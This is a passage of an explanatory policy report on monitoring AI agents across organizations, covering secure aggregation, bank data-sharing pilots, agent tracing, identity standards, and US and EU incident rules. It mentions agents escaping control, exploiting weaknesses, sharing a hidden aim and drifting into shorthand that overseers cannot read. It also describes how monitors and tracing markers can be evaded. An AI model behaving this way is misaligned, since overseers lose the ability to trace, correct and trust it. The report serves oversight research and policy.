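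Swift, the cooperative whose messaging network carries international payment instructions, tested shared fraud monitoring with 13 financial institutions and ten million artificial transactions (Swift, 2025). The jointly trained model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Google Cloud, a technology partner in the work, describes a design in which each bank trains a model on its own labelled past frauds.

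Swift's announcement does not give a false alarm rate, which makes the result hard to judge. A model that caught 40 frauds out of 100 instead of 20, with the same number of false alarms, would be a clear improvement. But a model could also catch twice as many frauds by flagging far more legitimate payments, and some banks might not want such a model. The test covered known frauds, so it gives little evidence of how well the model would detect new ones. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions.

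Federated learning has a more basic limitation for combined harms, which is that each bank still applies the trained model only to its own payments. The five banks in the structuring example might all benefit from learning from a sixth that a $9,000 cash deposit followed by an immediate transfer abroad is suspicious. But if each deposit looked ordinary, a better model at each bank would still miss the pattern, because nobody would have added up the deposits.

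### Finding a total without seeing the parts

A second method, secure aggregation, lets banks calculate a total while keeping their own numbers secret. It can also protect federated learning, where an attacker might otherwise reconstruct customer data from one bank's adjustments. Suppose banks A, B and C have counted 3, 5 and 2 suspicious transfers to the same company.

Each pair of banks secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One bank adds it and the other subtracts it. In this example, A and B choose 7, A and C choose 4, and B and C choose 6.

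| Bank | Own number | A–B mask | A–C mask | B–C mask | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7 | +4 | | 14 |
| B | 5 | −7 | | +6 | 4 |
| C | 2 | | −4 | −6 | −8 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The server receives 14, 4 and −8, which add up to 10. With any number of banks, if *x*ᵢ is bank *i*'s number and *r*ᵢⱼ is the mask it shares with bank *j*, bank *i* sends

*x*ᵢ + Σ *r*ᵢⱼ (for *j* > *i*) − Σ *r*ⱼᵢ (for *j* < *i*).

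Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel when the server adds the messages. Small masks would still reveal something, because a very large message would suggest that its sender held a large number. Real systems choose masks from a huge range and let the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the numbers ran from 0 to 99, C would send 92 instead of −8. The three messages would add up to 110, which wraps around to 10. Any number from 0 to 99 would then be equally likely in C's message, whatever number C held.

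The total can still reveal information. Bank A knows its own number is 3, so it learns that the other two hold 7 between them. If A and B share their numbers, they learn that C holds 2. Repeated totals add another risk. If C leaves and the total falls to 8 while A and B stay the same, everyone can work out C's number. Larger groups reduce these risks, as does a rule against publishing totals for groups that differ by only one member.

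However, a total of 10 does not show how the transfers were divided among the banks, and one bank could have all ten. An average can likewise hide a pattern that strongly affects only a few firms. The banks could run the procedure again, each entering 1 if its number was above an agreed cut-off and 0 if not, to learn how many were above it without learning which. But no total of this kind can show whether activity rose because of a plan or a public holiday.

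Secure aggregation also hides false reports. If C reports 0 instead of its true value of 2, it sends −10 instead of −8, and the total becomes 8. The server cannot detect the change because both numbers look random. Further cryptographic checks can prove that each value is within an allowed range, which would stop C from entering a million, but 0 is as plausible as 2. Detecting the lie requires a second record of the same activity. Such a record usually exists for payments and orders but may not exist for an agent's messages.

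An honest participant can make the total wrong by losing its connection. If C sends nothing, A and B's messages add up to 18 instead of 8, because C was supposed to cancel masks of 4 and 6. Practical versions let the remaining participants reconstruct the missing masks.

### Singapore shares suspicions

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, runs COSMIC, a platform that banks use to share real customer information. The central bank launched it on 1 April 2024 with six large banks. According to Finextra's *Singapore launches platform to tackle money laundering*, the banks may share information about a customer only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows "objectively defined" red flags. The platform initially targeted the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation.

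In the first year, this sharing led the banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. The banks also filed additional suspicious transaction reports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, recommended that Singapore expand the platform. Fintech News Singapore reports that the authority plans to add more banks to the platform and cover more types of risk within two years.

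The number of closures shows that banks acted on what they learned, but it is not a detection rate, because banks might have found some of the accounts anyway and a closed account does not prove a crime. It also doesn't show how many honest customers lost their accounts. The authority says it must balance wider sharing against the risk that banks will drop customers without good reason. COSMIC's design limits this risk, but it also means sharing starts only after a customer triggers a red flag, so COSMIC would miss a harmful pattern in which every customer looked normal.

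GRC Report's *FATF Praises Singapore's Financial Crime Framework as City-State Expands AI-Driven AML Defenses* describes a separate Singapore pilot that combines past transactions from five banks, with account details disguised, to train models to identify risky accounts earlier. The article gives no results.

### The Dutch banks pooled transactions

Five Dutch banks had already tried to pool ordinary transactions as well as suspicions. They founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) in July 2020, after a feasibility study of joint monitoring. In a pilot, they combined one year of real transactions in a single batch. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reports that they planned to replace five separate screening models with one joint model and to share data as close to real time as possible.

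There appears to be no published figure for how many launderers TMNL found that the banks would have missed, or for its false alarms. This is a serious gap in the evidence because TMNL was the most direct test of pooling on real data.

The project depended on the law from the start. When the banks founded it, they expected the Netherlands to amend its legislation to allow collective monitoring, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020). The European Union then agreed a new money-laundering regulation for all its members. In February 2024, a Dutch newspaper reported that TMNL could not continue in its existing form under the new rules. That July, O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024) reported that the banks had judged their model incompatible with the regulation and would look for one that complied.

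O'Donoghue later reported that the decision seemed "premature" to the Dutch financial intelligence unit. The consultancy Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) suggests that the new European rules may leave more room for partnerships that share information. TMNL closed over a legal conflict, so its closure is not evidence that pooling data failed to find launderers. Sharing records of AI agents' work would raise its own legal problems.

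### Using these methods for agents

These methods would be easiest to apply to payments by agents, because payments already pass through banks and card networks. Applying them to orders, code changes and messages is harder.

Banks increasingly use a common format for payment messages, but the BIS still lists inconsistent data as an obstacle to joint monitoring. Purchasing records vary much more. Two firms may give the same component different product codes, and one may count boxes while the other counts units. Code changes are more consistent because they normally identify a software library by name and version, but the same library can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another. Agents' messages have standard fields for the sender and time, but the important part is free text, so two agents can make the same request in completely different words.

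Hertha also relied on a payment system operator that could see transactions between all the banks. No equivalent operator can see the orders, code and messages that pass between organizations. Firms would have to send data to a new central monitor, and they would have to agree on what to send before anyone could tell whether it was useful.

Probably the hardest obstacle is that a monitor of agents has no confirmed cases to learn from, whereas banks have convictions and confirmed frauds. The monitor would have to look for anything unusual, which worked badly in Hertha. Researchers could create artificial examples by simulating markets full of agents. Hertha's results on unfamiliar schemes suggest that this might help, but the familiar and unfamiliar schemes were designed in the same project, so they may have been more alike than known and new schemes would be in practice.

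Investigations would also be less conclusive. A bank can ask where a customer's money came from, and the answer may prove a crime. A firm asked about its agent's order for 320 components could truthfully say that it wanted them, the price was fair and the agent was allowed to buy them. That answer would do little to help the monitor improve its next search.

A component shortage is an exception, because no past cases are needed to establish that makers have only 60,000 spare units. Buyers could agree on a product code and a unit of measure, then use secure aggregation to publish their total extra orders each week. If the total approached 60,000, suppliers could ration the component before it ran out, even if nobody knew why the agents were buying it. The total would not reveal harmful pairs of code changes or cascades of messages.

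## Who holds records of agent activity today

Anyone monitoring agents across firms would have to start with records already kept for other purposes. Firms keep purchase records for their accountants, card networks keep payment records to settle disputes and catch fraud, and developers keep logs to bill customers and look for abuse. Several of these parties could already see part of the combined effect of many agents' actions.

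### Who can see each action

The table shows what each party can normally see without a legal order. It assumes that the developer hosts the model itself.

| Action | Firm | Counterparty | Platform | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payee, amount, time and the account the agent used | Payments it receives | Bank or card network: payments by all its customers, usually without a list of the goods | The agent's request and any result that returns to the model | Banks' reports of suspicious activity |
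| Purchase order | Goods, price, supplier and approver | Orders from all its own customers | Marketplace: orders on its own site, but not orders that go directly to a supplier | The agent's request and any result that returns to the model | Little, outside special schemes such as US grain export reports |
| Code change | The change, test results and approvals | Usually only the finished software, unless the code is public | Code host: changes in every project it hosts | The code the agent read and wrote | Public code |
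| Message | Sender, recipient and time, and sometimes the text | Messages it receives | Mail provider: sender, recipient and time for all its customers, and the text while it stores the mail | Text the agent read and drafted | Almost nothing |

Platforms have the widest view of any one kind of action. Payments are the easiest to follow because they go through a bank or card network. When a firm orders directly from a supplier, only those two have a record. In the earlier example, 3,000 firms bought a scarce component from its makers. If there were ten makers of equal size, each would see about 300 customers order a total of 6,000 extra units, but it could not tell whether the whole market was buying more or it was winning customers from its rivals.

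The state mostly learns what somebody has decided to report. It can demand more, but officials first need to know whom to ask.

Some of these records are more trustworthy than others. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises firms to treat an agent's account of its own work as an unverified claim and to rely on the log of the system that received the action. Even a complete archive of messages may become hard to read, because agents that often deal with each other could drift from ordinary language into shorthand that people cannot follow.

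### The developer's partial view

When an agent runs on a hosted model, everything the model reads and writes passes through the host's servers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the host logs the input, output, time, session and customer account for each call to the model. No bank or supplier has a comparable record. If 2,000 of the component buyers used one developer's model, the developer could count how many of their agents had ordered the component that week across all suppliers.

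The developer would know much less about what happened next. It sees what reaches its own servers, but not what happens in the agent's tools or the firm's other software. The agent often passes an immediate result back to the model, such as an order number, so the log may show that a supplier accepted the order. The log would not normally show that a manager cancelled the order the next day, or that a factory elsewhere ran out of the part a month later.

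Short retention periods further limit what a developer can see. Business contracts commonly let a developer keep inputs and outputs for only about a month, and some customers negotiate terms that let it keep nothing. Logs kept for a month can be gone before anyone discovers a problem. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A developer could keep monthly counts after deleting the text, but it would have to decide in advance what to count.

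Many firms also buy access to a model through a cloud company that runs it on its own servers. The cloud company may then hold the logs, while the model's developer learns little beyond total usage. Specialist hosts such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve openly available models in the same way. If a firm runs a model on its own computers, no outside company sees the calls, so Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their proposal.

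To see how these gaps combine, suppose one developer's model places 60% of all agents' orders for a component. If half of those orders go through cloud companies, and a third of the rest come from customers whose contracts forbid retention, the developer has records of only 20% of all the agents' orders. That could still be a useful sample if the missing customers behave like the others.

### Three tiers of governance

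Gradient Institute's August 2026 report for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources sets out who can act on problems that arise between agents. It sorts agent systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust between agents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization | The same organization runs them all | Coding agents working on a private codebase |
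| Federated governance | Several organizations, by agreement | A shared framework vouches for its members | A procurement agent and a supplier's agent in a shared marketplace |
| Open environment | No central authority | Each agent must verify the other or treat it as hostile | A customer-service agent answering an unknown agent |

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources compares the federated tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. Such flights are routine because the two countries' regulators and air traffic control systems work under common rules, but few comparable rules exist for agents.

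Most firms do not yet connect their agents to other firms' agents on purpose. Gradient Institute consulted companies in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, and found that they mostly used agents internally or gave outward-facing agents narrow tasks with strict limits. But agents can affect one another through a market without being directly connected. In one of Gradient Institute's examples, many consumers' agents switch to an energy retailer that has cut its price slightly. The retailer then raises its price in response to the rush, so the agents all move to the next cheapest retailer, which also raises its price.

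Gradient Institute uses the term "population-scale monitoring gap" for the lack of anyone in a position to see such patterns. Within the federated tier, the report proposes that members share incident reports and build common tools that combine data from every member. An open environment has no central operator to run those tools. Firms could pool data voluntarily, but the methods are at an early stage and it is unclear what kind of institution would use them.

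The 3,000 component buyers fall into this gap. Each has a contract with its supplier, but the buyers have no agreement with one another, and most do not know who the others are.

### Logs that investigators can join

Suppose a buyer's log shows that its agent ordered 320 units, the supplier's log shows an order for 3,200, and the haulier's log shows a delivery to an old address. An investigator would need to match all three records to find the mistake. Gradient Institute calls it a "broken attribution chain" when this is impossible because the records cannot be linked across organizations.

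Its remedy would give every agent an identity that any counterparty could check and link to a responsible person or organization. Each participant would sign the records of its own agents' actions, and the signed records would form a shared log in which any later change was detectable. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can verify. It commits the participant to one version of events, so the supplier could not quietly change 3,200 to 320 once the dispute began, but it does not prove that the action happened.

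Joined logs help most when one agent's action leads to another's. If the buyers' agents had urged one another to stock up, signed records of their messages could show which one started it. But if the agents had all read the same news, an investigator could match all 3,000 orders to the suppliers' receipts and find nothing wrong with any of them. The logs would still make a market total more reliable, because buyers and suppliers would each have signed a figure for the same order.

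### Tracing an agent to its owner

An organization that deals with a troublesome agent may have no idea who runs it. Hugging Face had this problem after the July attack, even though OpenAI had detailed logs of the agents involved. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two kinds of evidence:

1. An authorized body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive string where the agent will read it. A reply to a support request might contain an invented reference code, for example.
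2. The agent passes the string to its model with the rest of the text.
3. The authorized body sends the string and a narrow time window to the company that hosts the model.
4. The host searches its logs for the string and finds the session and the customer account.

A malicious operator could filter or reword incoming text before the model receives it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use markers made from features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a telephone call, so that removing them would make the agent worse at its job. They report near-perfect detection with simple strings when nobody tries to evade them, and say that the task-based markers withstood attempts at evasion.

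The method works only while the agent is still reading new material, and only if the host keeps logs and cooperates. An authority that does not know which model the agent uses may have to ask several hosts. Above all, somebody must already suspect a particular agent, and a supplier has no reason to suspect a customer who places a normal order.

Suppliers could adapt the idea after a shortage, because every order confirmation already contains a unique number. Developers who still had their logs could search them for those numbers and report how many of the orders came from agents on each model. These counts would help investigators decide whether to examine one model more closely, though they would not reveal a hidden aim.

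### Agent identity standards

Reliable agent identities would make such searches less necessary. Card networks already register agents for payments, but that registration does not identify the agent when it sends an email or changes code. According to Gradient Institute, mature technical standards exist for digital credentials that agents could present anywhere, but no widely trusted organization issues these credentials. Its report's model for an issuer is Let's Encrypt, which brought encryption to most websites by giving out free, automated certificates. Nobody has the funding and standing to do the same for agents.

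Commercial platforms can issue identities to agents that run on their own services, but firms that host their own agents have no equivalent issuer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google may also adopt incompatible standards. Without a central register, no one can reliably notify everyone who might rely on a credential that it has been cancelled. Existing systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

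A count of agents is of little use unless each agent is linked to a responsible person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents each. Verified identities could expose an outside operator posing as 200 different customers, but they would reveal nothing unusual about 3,000 real firms whose agents had all read the same news.

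### What the US practices cover

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to agents that escape control. The document uses the term "SI control incidents" because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an incident requires one or more agents to take significant actions that nobody instructed. Those actions must also compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or keeping it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

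The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Operators should give agents as little access as possible and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any weakness. They should keep time-stamped logs that agents cannot alter, and have both people and models from a different family check important findings. After an incident, they should investigate similar agents, notify anyone whose systems the agents compromised, and test their controls before restarting. The agencies invite operators to report incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA.

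Whether a component shortage would meet the definition depends on how it came about.

- If the agents all reacted to the same news, their firms had authorized the orders and no control failed, so there was no control incident.
- If an outside operator tricked the agents into ordering, an adversary instructed them. The definition excludes actions that an adversary directs, however serious the result.
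- If the agents persuaded one another, it depends on their permissions. The agencies list unauthorized communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident, but a firm may have allowed its agent to email suppliers and other buyers.
- If the agents shared a hidden aim, nobody instructed them to pursue it. The definition includes implicit policies, and a firm could argue that its agent broke an unwritten rule against working for anyone else. But the order itself would look normal, so the firm would probably never raise the question.

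Even a shortage that met the definition might go unreported, since reporting is voluntary. The document is mainly for organizations that train and test advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's description of the main concern as unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems". In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder objects that about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached outside parties, none of which was training or testing an advanced agent at the time. The article also points out that the monitoring practices omit identity records and access tokens, which show what a deployed agent's account did. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so its co-founder has an interest in the argument, but a firm would need those records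 to check an agent's report of its own actions.

Later guidance may be broader. NIST (2026), a March report that drew on three workshops and a literature review, found gaps in the monitoring of AI systems after release. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to revise its general incident guidance, possibly adding a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also plans to study how to log and trace what AI systems do. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the workshop behind these plans asked for common reporting formats and for contracts that require AI suppliers to notify customers of incidents.

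A common format could still miss combined effects. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short record of each incident or near-miss, stating the agent's assignment, what it did beyond that assignment, how people detected and contained the problem, and any effect on third parties. If authorized orders together caused a shortage, the entry for what the agent did beyond its assignment would be blank. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has a more suitable approach because it separates incidents that caused harm from hazards that plausibly could. However, its monitor collects cases from the news, so someone must first notice the harm and connect it to AI.

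### What the EU rules cover

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California has since passed a law that requires it of large developers. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reporting for AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and Article 55 places a separate reporting duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

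The law firm Freshfields describes a serious incident under Article 73 as an incident or malfunction of a high-risk system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes. The legal guide Agent Liability EU lists them as death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Under the Act, a disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible to count.

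The word "indirectly" makes this definition broad. If the missing component were used in ventilators and a patient died because a hospital could not get one, the death would qualify. The requirement that a high-risk system be involved is harder to meet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists the main high-risk areas, which include critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. An agent that buys parts for a manufacturer would not normally fall into any of them. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification would treat agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose as one system. That could help meet this requirement if the agents had a plan, but buyers' agents that merely reacted to the same news would not be coordinating. The EU has also postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

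*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticizes the draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident through one event. It calls for the guidelines to cover cumulative harms and harms from interactions between systems, and to let outsiders such as researchers report them. Outside reporting would matter for a shortage, which a supplier or trade journalist might notice before any firm that runs an agent.

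The developer's duty fits combined effects better, because developers can see across customers. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a copy of the draft guidelines on Article 73, does not cover this duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires developers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay. The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a developer can report only what it knows, and it may never learn that its customers' orders caused a shortage.

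OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers and trainers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the law required this report but may not require one for future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it required even this one. Arnold and Llerena take the attack as evidence that information-sharing requirements need improving. If it is unclear whether a developer must report a break-in by hundreds of agents, a developer could easily conclude that it has no duty to report thousands of permitted purchases.

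Financial firms have separate reporting rules. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, their AI incidents require a further report under the AI Act only if they involve fundamental rights. Firms report major computer system failures to financial regulators under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A wave of ordinary withdrawals by agents might fit neither category, because it would involve no rights violation and no system failure.

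### Liability when no firm broke a rule

A hospital that lost money in the shortage would probably struggle to recover it from the buyers. It would usually have to show that a firm had breached a duty and that the breach caused the loss. Each firm ordered only 20 of the 60,000 extra units, so the shortage would have been almost as bad without any one firm's order. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In 1980 California's supreme court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy claim from its makers according to each maker's market share, because the women could not prove whose pills had harmed them. But DES itself was harmful, whereas a normal order for parts is not. A claim against the developer would be stronger if a fault in its model had caused the orders, but the hospital would need the developer's records to prove it. Insurance may not cover the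 loss either. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley have sought to exclude AI liabilities that arise from systemic risks.

### Obstacles to pooling the records

Rival firms can break competition law by exchanging current prices or purchasing plans, even through a third party, because the information makes it easier for them to act together against suppliers or customers. For many years, until regulators withdrew it in 2023, US guidance for the health care industry described an exchange they would not normally challenge. An independent body had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than a quarter. A monitor of component orders could easily include enough firms, but three-month-old data would arrive too late to prevent a shortage.

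Publishing a current total could also start a rush among buyers, as a public count of withdrawals might have worsened the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Sending the total only to a regulator would reduce both problems.

Privacy law can conflict with investigators' needs. European rules require organizations to collect only the personal data they need and delete it when they no longer need it, while the US practices recommend keeping agents' reasoning and even the actions that software refused. The National Law Review advises firms to reconcile these demands before an incident. One partial solution, described in Gradient Institute's report, is to have agents work with placeholders, such as a code in place of a customer's name, while separate software inserts the real details only for recipients entitled to them. Investigators could then read the agent's log without learning who the customer was.

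Firms also have commercial secrets to protect. A large order for an unusual chip may reveal a new product months before its launch. Removing the buyer's name does not help much if only one company makes anything that uses the chip.

Cost is another obstacle. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can solve individual cases with existing methods, but expect too many cases to investigate by hand. They compare this with public reports of software flaws, which more than tripled between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 of these reports in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. Eurasia Review warns that a reporting standard only the largest laboratories can afford would leave smaller ones less able to find and share dangerous failures, and suggests common templates and shared test facilities. Firms that only use agents have an additional reason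 to hold back, because they would pay to prepare the data while most of the benefit went to others.

### The danger of a body that sees everything

An organization with access to most firms' payments, orders, code and messages would know which companies were about to fail, who paid which political campaign and whom journalists had been writing to. Its staff could sell the information, and a government could use it against opponents. An attacker would need to break into one place instead of thousands. The objection is especially strong for people who worry about an AI takeover, because the organization would probably rely on AI systems to analyze so many records, and that access would put a system that wanted power in a very strong position to gain it.

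A monitor could collect only a few statistics, such as total orders for a scarce component, using secure aggregation to avoid seeing any individual firm's figure. This would protect firms well, but the monitor would miss any harm that the chosen statistics did not cover.

Investigators could also leave records where they are and ask for specific searches. Chocron and colleagues propose a tracing method that works this way. Agents do not have to reveal their owners continuously. The host answers only authorized requests about a short period, limits how many it accepts, and records each one for later audit. But the host keeps each request secret from the account holder, so an innocent firm might never learn that an authority had asked about it. Courts or independent auditors would have to check that authorities were not misusing the searches.

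Delays need even less information. Gradient Institute suggests a compulsory pause between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, or a clearance period during which a firm can cancel a deal. In its example, a company authorizes an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a several-day negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A clearance period would have let the company withdraw without anyone outside the deal having to read anything.

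A delay on large transactions would do little about many small ones. In the earlier example of 2,000 firms that each withdraw $50,000 from a bank, a one-day hold on withdrawals above $100,000 would not affect any of them. The hold would have to depend on the day's total, which a bank can work out from its own records. When buyers spread their orders over ten suppliers, somebody has to collect figures from all ten. Gradient Institute notes that no standards body has brought platform operators together to plan automatic pauses across several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's business because of a false alarm.
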